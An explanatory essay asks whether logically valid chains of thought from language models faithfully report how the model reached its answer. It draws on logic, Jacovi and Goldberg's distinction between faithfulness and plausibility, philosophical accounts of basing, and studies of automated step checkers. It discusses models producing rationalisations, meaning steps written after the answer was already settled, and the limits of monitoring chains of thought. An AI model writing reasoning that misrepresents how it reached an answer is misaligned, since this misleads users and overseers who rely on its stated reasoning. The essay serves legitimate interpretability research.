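# Does valid written reasoning show how a language model reached its answer?

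## Arguments, truth and the written reasoning of language models

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Given a question, it can answer straight away, or it can first write a series of steps and then a conclusion. These steps are its written reasoning, also called a chain of thought in the technical literature. They often resemble a worked solution in a textbook, and a reader can check whether each line follows from the lines above it and whether the facts at the top match the question.

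If the steps in a model's written reasoning pass a check, the reader knows that the text contains a good argument for the answer. Knowing how the model got the answer requires separate evidence, although people ordinarily take a pupil's working as a record of what the pupil did. A few terms from logic help to show why separate evidence is needed.

### Premises, validity and soundness

In logic, an argument consists of a conclusion and the statements offered in support of it. A *premise* is a statement that the argument starts from without proving. An argument is *valid* if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which "a valid point" is just a good one. A valid argument can have absurd premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example with the premises that all toasters are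 made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device. The argument concludes that all toasters are time-travel devices, and it is valid because this would have to be true if both premises were.

Most logicians hold that validity depends only on an argument's form, meaning what remains once letters replace the particular things it mentions. "All A are B; no B are C; therefore no A are C" is valid whatever A, B and C are. Validity can therefore be checked mechanically, without any knowledge of the argument's subject, but this kind of check can't detect a false premise.

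An argument is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. Sound arguments always have true conclusions, but a true conclusion does not show that the argument for it was sound, or even valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. Every line of this was true in John Paul II's lifetime, but the argument is invalid because plenty of people live at the Vatican without being pope. The same form would prove that the Earth is a basketball because both are round. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore does not show that its conclusion is false.

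Written reasoning is usually a chain of several steps. A chain is *locally valid* if each step follows from the lines before it, even if those lines are false or irrelevant to the question.

### A sum about pens

Suppose a model is asked how much change is due when someone buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. The answer is £8. Here are four chains of reasoning that the model might write.

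| | Written steps | Premises | Do the steps follow? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 4 × £3 = £12; £20 − £12 = £8 | true | yes | £8, right |
| (b) | Price misread as £2: 4 × £2 = £8; £20 − £8 = £12 | one false | yes | £12, wrong |
| (c) | Misread as six pens at £2: 6 × £2 = £12; £20 − £12 = £8 | two false | yes | £8, right |
| (d) | 3 × 4 = 14; 20 − 14 = 8 | true | no | £8, right |

Chain (a) is a sound argument. Chain (b) is valid and would pass a check of its arithmetic alone, but it starts from a false premise and reaches a false conclusion. Chain (c) contains two misreadings, which cancel because 6 × 2 happens to equal 4 × 3. Its arithmetic and final answer are both correct, so only a comparison with the original question would reveal the misreadings. In chain (d) the facts are right but the calculation has two errors, since 3 × 4 is 12 and 20 − 14 is 6. The first error makes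 the change £2 too small and the second adds the £2 back, so an examiner who marks only final answers would give (d) full marks.

"3 × 4 = 14" could also be treated as a false premise, in which case (d) has a different fault from the one in the table. Logicians face the same choice with arguments such as "Juan is a bachelor, therefore Juan is not married". Some add the hidden premise that all bachelors are unmarried, to make the argument formally valid. For arithmetic, the simplest convention is to count facts taken from the question as premises and calculations as steps. Then a misread price is a false premise, and a miscalculation is a step that does not follow.

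Chains (b) and (c) are locally valid, but neither solves the problem as set. A chain is *valid for the problem* if its steps follow, it starts from the facts the question gives, and it ends at what the question asks for. A chain that multiplied 4 by £3 and ended at £12 would contain no error, but it would fail the last requirement, because £12 is the price of the pens and the question asks for the change.

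Even a sound chain may not show how the model reached its answer. The model might have computed £8 before it wrote any of these lines, then produced chain (a), word for word, as a *rationalisation*, meaning reasons written to support an answer that something else had settled. A pupil does the same thing by looking up the answer at the back of the book and then filling in working that may be flawless. Chain (a) is sound whether or not the model used it to reach £8, because soundness depends only on how the statements relate to one another and to the facts. Chain (d) may be more revealing, because it would be something of a coincidence for two errors to cancel exactly, and a reader might suspect that the £8 came from somewhere else.

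### How a model produces its steps and its answer

The suspicion is easy to picture for a human pupil, but for a language model it depends on how the model generates text. Only the outline of that process matters here.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point it takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and picks one. It adds that token to the text and starts again. The question, the steps and the answer therefore form one growing string. When the model comes to write the "8", its input contains "£20 − £12" from the steps, and it also still contains the four pens, the £3 and the £20 note from the question. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given":

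P(steps, answer | question) = P(steps | question) × P(answer | question, steps)

In the last factor, the answer depends on both the question and the steps, and the equation does not determine how much each contributes.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small artificial tasks ("autoregressive" means producing text token by token). It reduces reasoning to a problem, one intermediate step and a solution, and describes two extremes. In perfect stepwise reasoning, the solution depends only on the intermediate step, so it would stay the same if the problem were hidden. In perfect skip-step reasoning, the solution depends only on the problem, and the intermediate step has no effect on it. Either kind of model can write a consistent chain, so an observer who sees only that chain cannot tell which kind produced it.

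A model can do only a limited amount of computation without writing. Nearly all leading systems use a design called the transformer, in which each token passes up through a fixed stack of processing layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can move back down only through a written token, which enters again at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that a transformer must use its written text as working memory when a task needs a long enough series of dependent calculations. This is a reason to expect that written steps sometimes contribute to the answer. The argument is weaker for easy problems, such as a sum with one multiplication and one subtraction. It also shows only that the model uses some information in the text, which may not be the information an English-speaking reader would take from it.

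Language models now routinely write out reasoning before they answer. Companies sell *reasoning models*, which do this without being asked. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, depending on the problem. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to this feature in its Claude models, Claude restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the ones that fail, then draws on all this for its final answer. On some Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers cannot switch the reasoning off. Reasoning before answering improves results on hard problems, which is good evidence that the reasoning contributes something overall, but this does not establish that a particular answer came from the steps written before it.

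### Faithful and plausible

Researchers had terms for this gap before chains of thought became common. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss explanations of language-processing software in general. They call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents the process behind the model's output. They credit these definitions to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers kept measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness, and their paper became a standard reference for the distinction.

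The confusion can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to show how the model reached it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because the judge will act on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, however carefully the raters work. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of a model's decisions. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would do well because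 they would soon learn to trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and ignore the rest, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. The same could hold for chains of thought. If good-looking steps tend to accompany right answers, a reader can benefit from checking the steps without learning how the model reached its answers.

Validity also differs from plausibility. An argument is valid only if its steps follow, but an invalid argument can still be plausible to readers who miss the error. Readers can judge both validity and plausibility from the text alone. They cannot judge faithfulness this way, because it concerns the relation between the text and the computation that produced the answer.

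The pen example shows that a chain can have either soundness or faithfulness without the other. If a model actually took the price to be £2 and calculated from there, chain (b) would be a faithful report of an unsound argument. If a model computed £8 by some other route and then presented chain (a) as the way it got there, chain (a) would be an unfaithful report, even though its steps are sound. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains, makes the same distinction. Its instructions to the judge model say that flawed reasoning can be genuine and that correct steps may have had no causal part in the answer.

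Some papers also require faithful reasoning to be correct. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), about models that repeat their internal computation instead of writing more text, counts a process as faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and causally tied to the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* similarly requires the intermediate step to be right before it calls a chain perfectly faithful. Under either definition, chain (b) could not qualify, even if it recorded exactly what happened. It seems better here to use "faithful" to mean only that the text correctly reports what produced the answer, because reasoning can be valid without having produced the answer, and it helps to have separate names for the two properties.

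Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful everywhere. They ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe the process directly in a form that settles the question. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as changing a written step to see whether the answer changes, and the results can differ across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

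### What users of current products see

As of December 2026, readers cannot see the actual steps of most of the leading commercial models, unlike in the cases discussed so far.

No setting on Anthropic's developer service returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can ask for a summary, but by default the newer models return only an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which developers can pass back to continue a conversation. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies a summary only on request. Google's guide for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models describes summaries too. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the corresponding page for the Grok models, describes summaries for Grok 4.7 and encryption of the reasoning itself. By contrast, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the chain of thought with the answer, and Mistral includes a full block of thinking before the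 answer on models such as Mistral Medium 3.5 when the developer sets reasoning effort to high.

A summary of a model's reasoning is one step further from the answer than the reasoning itself. Anthropic's guide includes a sample in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary consists of three divisions with remainders and the result, 21. A reader can verify in a minute that every line is correct. But Anthropic says that a different model writes the summaries and that the reasoning model never receives them, so these lines cannot have caused the answer. At best, they accurately condense reasoning that did. A summariser could correct a faulty step or leave out an embarrassing one, and the reader could not tell. Google tells developers that they can use its summaries to see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". That is true only if the summary accurately reflects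 the raw reasoning and the raw reasoning is faithful.

The steps in the visible answer are another separate text. In Anthropic's sample, the response begins "I'll use the Euclidean algorithm", although the reasoning summarised just above it has already reached 21. This isn't deceptive, since teachers also work through problems at the blackboard that they have already solved. But a user who checks the worked solution is checking an explanation the model wrote after it had finished reasoning.

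To test whether a reasoning step affected the answer, an experimenter has to alter that step and let the model continue from the altered text. Editing a summary that the model never reads would not test this.

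## What it means to reach a conclusion through reasoning

Even when an experiment shows that an answer depends on a written step, whether the model reached the answer through that step is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed, because people can also have a good argument for something they believe for a different reason.

### Implication and inference

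Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, distinguishes implication, a relation among statements that holds without exception, from inference, in which a person revises their beliefs. He objects when logicians call the pattern "p; if p then q; therefore q" a rule of inference, because the pattern describes implication, and no exceptionless rule of logic specifies how people should revise their beliefs.

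Suppose a shopper believes she paid for four £3 pens with a £20 note, and the cashier hands her £12 in change. Her beliefs imply that the cashier has given her £4 too much. She might accept that, or she might decide that she misread the price. The implication is the same either way and doesn't determine which belief she should give up. Harman adds that people should not draw most implications of their beliefs, since there are endlessly many and nearly all are trivial.

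Lewis Carroll had made a related point in a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise takes a small argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, has Achilles write it in his notebook, and still does not accept Z. So Achilles asks it to accept D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too. Months later, Achilles is still writing down steps, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one.

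Philosophers often conclude that a rule of inference differs from a premise. Harman points out that giving the Tortoise a rule would not help either, because it could accept "from A and B, infer Z" and still not infer Z. It lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and Achilles cannot supply that by writing another line. A and B already entail Z, so his notebook contained a valid argument from the start, but the Tortoise had made no inference. Like the lines in the notebook, a "therefore" in a model's written reasoning does not show that an inference was made. The word would look the same whether the model got its conclusion from the lines above or from somewhere else.

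### Having a reason and believing for that reason

In epistemology, the study of knowledge, the *basing relation* is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Blake-Turner (2022), in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, introduces it with an example in which he has two reasons to take his umbrella. Rain is a good reason to take it, but he takes it only because it goes with his outfit.

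The same thing happens with beliefs. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter describe Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain. In one version, Sam trusts the forecast and so believes it will rain. In another, she doesn't trust forecasts but woke up feeling sure it would rain. Her evidence is equally good in both versions, so in both she has what epistemologists call *propositional justification*, meaning that good reasons for the claim are available to her. She has *doxastic justification* only in the first version, because it requires her to hold the belief on the basis of those reasons.

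Most philosophers now explain basing in terms of causes. The main argument, as Blake-Turner presents it, is that people usually have several good reasons for what they do, and something has to determine which one they acted on. For example, a pupil could find the £8 change by subtracting £12 from £20, by counting up from £12, or by setting aside £5 for each pen and getting £2 back four times. All three arguments are sound, so listing them doesn't show which one the pupil used, or whether the pupil copied the answer from a neighbour. The causal history of the answer would show this.

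### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer argued against causal accounts in 1971 with an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. Someone has committed eight murders. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer, however, has absolute faith in tarot cards, and comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it.

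He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client did not commit the eighth murder. He follows it and recognises that it is correct. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims is already known. The proof doesn't have enough emotional force to overcome this wish. Only his faith in the cards does, and without it he would doubt his client again.

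Lehrer thought the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief is based on the proof even though the proof neither produced the belief nor sustains it. A belief could then be based on a reason that doesn't cause it.

Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing. He replied in 1979 that if he clearly imagines that the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows". *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of work on basing, explains why many others agree. For the example to work, the proof must make no difference to the belief, not even as partial support, and once that is clear, the claim that the lawyer knows looks much weaker.

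Bondy and Carter defend Lehrer's claim about basing, though not necessarily his claim about knowledge. They argue that the lawyer makes a normal inference from evidence he understands, and that this is enough for his belief to be based on that evidence. In their simpler version, a lawyer works for brain scientists who have made the evidence unable to affect her belief. She reasons carefully, sees that the evidence is good, and would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter ask defenders of causal accounts to explain why the evidence's lack of causal influence should matter when she has drawn the inference.

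Intuitions about such cases differ, and this one may never be settled. Lehrer, Goldman, and Bondy and Carter agree that the cards, not the proof, produced the lawyer's belief in his client's innocence. They disagree about whether the belief can still count as based on the proof, and so about whether it is justified or amounts to knowledge. Whether written reasoning is faithful is a question about what produced the answer, so it does not depend on resolving their disagreement.

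### Four accounts and an answer the model already had

In the earlier example, the model computes £8 before writing anything and then produces flawless working for it. The early computation corresponds to the cards, and the written steps correspond to the proof. Whether the answer is based on the steps depends on which account of basing one accepts.

On **causal accounts**, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this includes a reason that *sustains* a belief that began in some other way. So the steps may have influenced the answer even though the model had £8 early. Perhaps the model would have changed its answer if the subtraction had come out differently, in which case the steps helped sustain it. If the steps had no influence, the answer was not based on them, however good they were.

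The early computation and the written steps might instead both be at work, each enough to produce £8 alone, which is called *overdetermination*. The encyclopedia's analogy is a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would keep it standing. Most causal theorists would say that the answer is then based on both. An experimenter who removed only the steps would see no change in the answer, so a test has to allow for a second sufficient cause.

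The bigger difficulty for causal accounts is explaining what "in the right way" means. Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia. His belief that he sees her rattles him, so he spills his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. The first belief helped cause the second, but it was not his reason for it. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Written steps could affect a model's answer in a similarly roundabout way. Suppose the line "4 × £3 = £12" resembled a line from a puzzle in the model's training data and prompted the model to recall that puzzle's answer, which was also £8. Deleting the line might well change the answer, even though the model had not used it as arithmetic.

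**McCain's interventionist account.** Kevin McCain (2012) tries to exclude deviant chains with a more exact notion of cause. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way, leaving aside any redundant causes. X is a *direct* cause if changing it would still change Y when everything else causally relevant is set aside. A belief is based on a set of reasons if each is a direct and actual cause of it, and if together they would produce it without any of its other direct causes. In the tea example, the pain directly causes the belief that one's leg hurts, while seeing Sylvia is only an indirect cause, so the belief is not based on seeing her.

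As a result, distant premises don't count as reasons for a belief. In McCain's example, Sally believes p and "if p then q", and infers q. She then infers t from q and "if q then t". On McCain's account, her belief in t is not based on her belief in p, though he replies that it still *depends* on p. Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, lists the treatment of direct causes as one of two problems for the theory.

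The restriction is awkward for a long chain of written steps, because a reader wants to know whether the whole chain mattered, not only its last line. The reader also can't tell from the text which lines were direct causes, since the model still has the question and every earlier line as input when it writes its answer. The demand for regular change is still useful. If someone changed the £12 to £13 and the model then answered £7, its answer would have changed as the arithmetic requires, which accidental recall of an old puzzle would not easily explain.

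Marshall Swain proposed a counterfactual account to keep a link with causation while agreeing with Lehrer about the lawyer. He allowed a belief to be based on a reason that did not cause it but *would have* if the actual cause had been absent while the reason and the belief were still there. He called such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. Suppose the lawyer has no faith in the cards but still has the proof and still believes in the client's innocence. His wish to think the client guilty must then be gone, since it would have blocked the belief. Without that wish, the proof would have caused the belief.

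By this standard, our model's answer probably is based on its written steps, since a model that can do the sum would have used them if it had not already computed £8. But this standard concerns what the model could have done, so it may mislead a reader who wants to know what the model did. Joseph Tolliver's objection to Swain illustrates the problem. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she had somehow lost the measurement but kept both beliefs, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, even though she inferred the period from the length. Similarly, Swain's test could count a model's answer as based on its written steps even if the model started from £8 and constructed the steps to fit it.

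**Doxastic accounts** hold that whether a belief is based on a reason depends on how the believer views that reason. In a simple version, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief. The lawyer easily meets this condition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cult member, Ezekiel, who accepts his leader's claim that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It is hard to believe that all his other beliefs, such as those about the weather or his shoe size, are now based on his belief in God.

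For a model, the nearest counterpart to such a belief would be an internal endorsement of the steps. A model could write "this shows that the change is £8" after any derivation, so that sentence would be poor evidence of endorsement. Even if the model did endorse the steps, they might not have influenced its answer. Bondy and Carter quote an objection from Wallbridge (2018) that doxastic accounts fail to capture how the basis of a belief explains why someone holds it. They reply that not every explanation has to be causal. That may be enough to defend their view of justification, but an account of how a model produced its answer has to be causal.

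### An attempt to apply the idea to language models

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that language models' outputs systematically lack proper basing. The paper uses such terms to describe measurable features of what a model produces, without attributing mental states to it. It mostly concerns explanations of actions, and its evidence comes from experiments on two technical tasks.

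In the first task, a model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the software that turns program code into machine code. It had only indirect measurements of what the hardware was doing. In the second task, it adjusted 24 settings for training a neural network and had direct measurements, such as the training error. In each of a trial's ten rounds, the model stated a hypothesis and chose an action, and Chacón Sartori checked both against the measurements.

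| Task | Actions that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a neural network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model proposed to gain speed by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became at most about 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at roughly 22.2%. In the tuning task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training and chose a remedy, but the error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

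Chacón Sartori infers that correct actions do not result from correct explanations. The figures do show that a coherent explanation is weak evidence of a correct one, at least in these two tasks, and Chacón Sartori says that two tasks establish only that the pattern is possible. But the figures do not show that the actions were not based on the explanations, because an action can be based on a false explanation. The lawyer believed in his client's innocence because of the cards, even though the cards were unreliable. Likewise, the model may have chosen its compiler instruction because of its hypothesis that this would reduce cache misses. A correct explanation can also lead to a wrong action, just as a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad treatment. To find out whether an action came from the stated hypothesis, one would have to change the hypothesis and see whether the action changed. Comparing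 hypotheses with measurements does not test this.

### Whether language models infer at all

All the accounts of basing above were designed for creatures with beliefs. Some philosophers doubt that a language model can draw an inference in the first place, in which case none of its answers would be based on reasons. (Engineers use "inference" for any running of a trained model, which is a separate technical sense.)

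Much of this debate goes back to Paul Boghossian's *taking condition*, the requirement that a thinker must take the premises to support a conclusion in order to infer it. Taking is surprisingly hard to define. If it is a belief about premises and conclusions, small children may be unable to reason. Yet a child playing hide-and-seek can work out that a friend who left his bicycle by the tree must be hiding behind the hedge. Bondy and Carter think that such a child does have a rudimentary idea of a good reason.

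Taking a premise to support a conclusion also doesn't seem to be enough for inference. Ram Neta imagines Roderick, a dying philosopher who learns that his one achievement, the solution to a famous problem, is mistaken. Roderick believes that this failure would show that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, and the despair leads him to believe that his life was worthless. He believed the premise and accepted that it supported the conclusion, and his belief in the premise even helped cause his belief in the conclusion, but he did not infer the conclusion from the premise.

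Other theories have weaker requirements. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a transition from one structured mental representation to another as an inference if a formal rule built into the mind produces it, whether or not the thinker has any view about whether the first supports the second. Buckner counts some judgements of similarity as inferences, such as a lioness's recognition that a giraffe stuck in sand is safe to hunt. A language model might count as making an inference under one of these theories but not another.

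In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They distinguish inference from association by what can change the step from one thought to the next. Reasons can change an inference, but an association changes only when one item repeatedly appears without the other, or through new rewards and penalties. They argue that further training changes models in just these associative ways. A model often corrects itself in conversation when a user gives it a reason, but they do not count this as a reason changing an inference. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, must be encoded in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, which do not change during a conversation. They conclude that nothing said in a conversation can become a belief or a reason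 on which the model acts.

If that is right, a model's own written steps cannot be its reasons either, because they too appear while the weights are frozen. That conclusion seems hasty. A person halfway through a sum holds the £12 in mind for a few seconds without storing it permanently, and it can still be their reason for the next line. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. If a model can have passing judgements, they could be encoded in its temporary internal activity instead of its weights.

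Some views are more permissive. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that reasoning in these models is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty. *Language and Thought* (2025) treats text prediction as a basic model of inference in language, though it accepts that only some predictions qualify as inference. Even if every answer from a model were an inference, we would still need to find out which inputs the model inferred it from. For example, the model that computed £8 early might have inferred it from the question alone.

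If models turn out to have no beliefs, some of the philosophers' questions would make no sense, such as whether a model is justified in believing its answer or whether it takes its premises to support its conclusion. Harman's idea of reasoning as a change of belief would not apply literally either. But researchers could still ask the causal questions, which require only a written step and an answer. They could ask whether the step affected the answer, whether it did so through its content, and whether something else would have produced the same answer without it.

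## How the validity of written steps is checked, and what the checks miss

A reader can tell from the text alone whether each step follows from the lines before it. On harder problems this takes a lot of skill and time, so researchers have tried to automate it. They usually test their automatic checkers against the judgments of human markers, who also make mistakes.

### Human marking

Human markers read the problem, the model's solution and often an official solution, then judge each step or grade the whole solution. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent competition problems. Marking the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes a step. The experts accepted 58% of the steps overall. They accepted more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps, but only 4 of its 72 solutions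 were free of errors.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it gives more weight to larger disagreements. Some of the disagreement is probably about how many points to deduct for an error. Ospanov and colleagues cite a figure of about 90% agreement when markers only pass or fail a solution. But in *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, two experts reached an unweighted kappa of only 0.52 to 0.57. When an automatic checker disagrees with an expert, the expert may therefore sometimes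 be the one who is wrong.

### Models trained to score steps

A *process reward model* scores a reasoning step, given the question and the steps before it. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) used such scores to choose the best of several sampled solutions, and Uesato and colleagues also used them in training. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) cites both as evidence that feedback on intermediate steps can improve results.

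A high score doesn't always mean that a step is correct. Pandit and colleagues object that these models measure whether a step *could* lead to the right final answer. One way to produce the training labels is to sample many continuations from a step and count how many reach the right final answer. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 14" but corrects the error in most continuations and still reaches the correct answer of £8, this method would label the false line as a good step.

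Process reward models also do much worse on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench, an older test in which the checker must find the first wrong step, but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. (The score combines success on flawed and flawless solutions, and is low if either is low.) Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPRM* that a newer and smaller model, GPRM-14B, scored 75.8 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general-purpose model with no special training as a checker, scored 87.9 on the same test.

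Zhang and colleagues report that checkers make many mistakes because they cannot see later steps. A checker put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without access to later steps and in 15.7% with it, largely because it no longer penalised detours that the model later corrected. Reasoning models often try an idea and drop it, and a guess that the model abandons is not a flaw in its final argument.

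### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge a solution. It receives the problem and the solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and writes a verdict with an explanation. Researchers often report its *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of correct items it accepts and the share of incorrect items it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. On individual steps in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 scored 86.5% and the Qwen process reward model scored 55.8%. The weaker judges failed mostly because they accepted nearly every step.

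*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of whole proofs and found average balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%. It made judges reject correct proofs, perhaps because they stopped tracking how the whole argument fitted together.

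Assigning partial credit is even harder. All the models that Ospanov and colleagues tested scored below a weighted kappa of 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so today's best judges are probably better than these figures suggest.

Naik and colleagues describe two common ways in which judges miss errors. Sometimes the judge repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. In other cases it invents a missing justification and, without mentioning the gap, approves the repaired proof instead of the one it was given. The researchers made use of this second habit with a prompt that tells the judge to repair the proof first and then reject the original if the repair was substantial.

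### Errors that later steps inherit

Checking whether a step follows means taking the earlier lines as given. In the pen example, the first line of chain (b) gives the price incorrectly as £2, but the later calculations follow from that price, so a purely local check passes them. The check can detect the error only if it also compares the first line with the question.

When a checker finds a false line, researchers have to decide how to mark the lines that depend on it. In ProcessBench, the task is only to find the first error. Hard2Verify marks every step derived from a mistake as wrong. Many school examiners do the opposite and give credit for correct working from a wrong figure, which they call "error carried forward". Whether a step that follows logically from a mistake counts as correct therefore depends on the marking scheme.

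Mukherjee and colleagues call a step an *accumulation error* if it is valid in itself but rests on at least one incorrect premise. Their method first asks a language model to identify each step's premises, meaning the smallest set of earlier lines sufficient to verify it. The model then checks each step for faults of its own, using only that step's premises as context when it checks the logic. Finally, a program, rather than the model, follows the links between steps and their premises and labels any otherwise correct step that depends on a faulty one as an accumulation error.

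They tested this on solutions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had written to school and competition problems. For school problems where the final answer was wrong, two larger models labelled the following shares of steps correctly:

| Checker and context | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps with an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all earlier lines | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
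| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier lines | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The method does much better on inherited errors, but it can only trace errors that the checker has already found. GPT-4o missed nearly half of the original errors, and steps that depended only on those would still look sound. The reference labels are also imperfect, since they came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with 5 of the error labels.

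### Translating steps into logic

Logic software can check a step without relying on anyone's impression of it, but the step must first be translated into formulas. In *LogicTrack* (2026), by Hu, Yang and colleagues, a model divides each step into the facts it uses, its unstated assumptions (such as "a father is a parent") and its conclusion, and a language model translates these into formulas. The software, called a solver, then adds the *negation* of the conclusion to the facts and assumptions and checks for a contradiction. For the pens, it would take "there are four pens", "each costs £3" and "the total is the number times the price", and add "the total is not £12". These cannot all be true, so it follows that the total is £12.

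The solver can also refute a step, by showing that the premises imply the opposite, or it can fail to decide. When Hu and colleagues applied the method to ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the puzzles correctly, but 64% of its steps failed verification. GPT-5-nano answered every puzzle correctly, and only 11% of its steps failed. A step may fail because it skips something obvious or was mistranslated, and an undecided step may be beyond the solver's ability, so Gemini's failure rate doesn't show that most of its steps were invalid.

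Translation is easiest when the original resembles formal logic. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that language models translated ProntoQA's template sentences accurately but did much worse on naturally written problems, where the logical structure is often implicit. Suppose a solution includes the step "she pays with a £20 note, so she gets £8 back". The translator has to supply the £12 total and the rule that change is payment minus price. Whether the step passes will depend partly on how readily the translator fills in such missing information.

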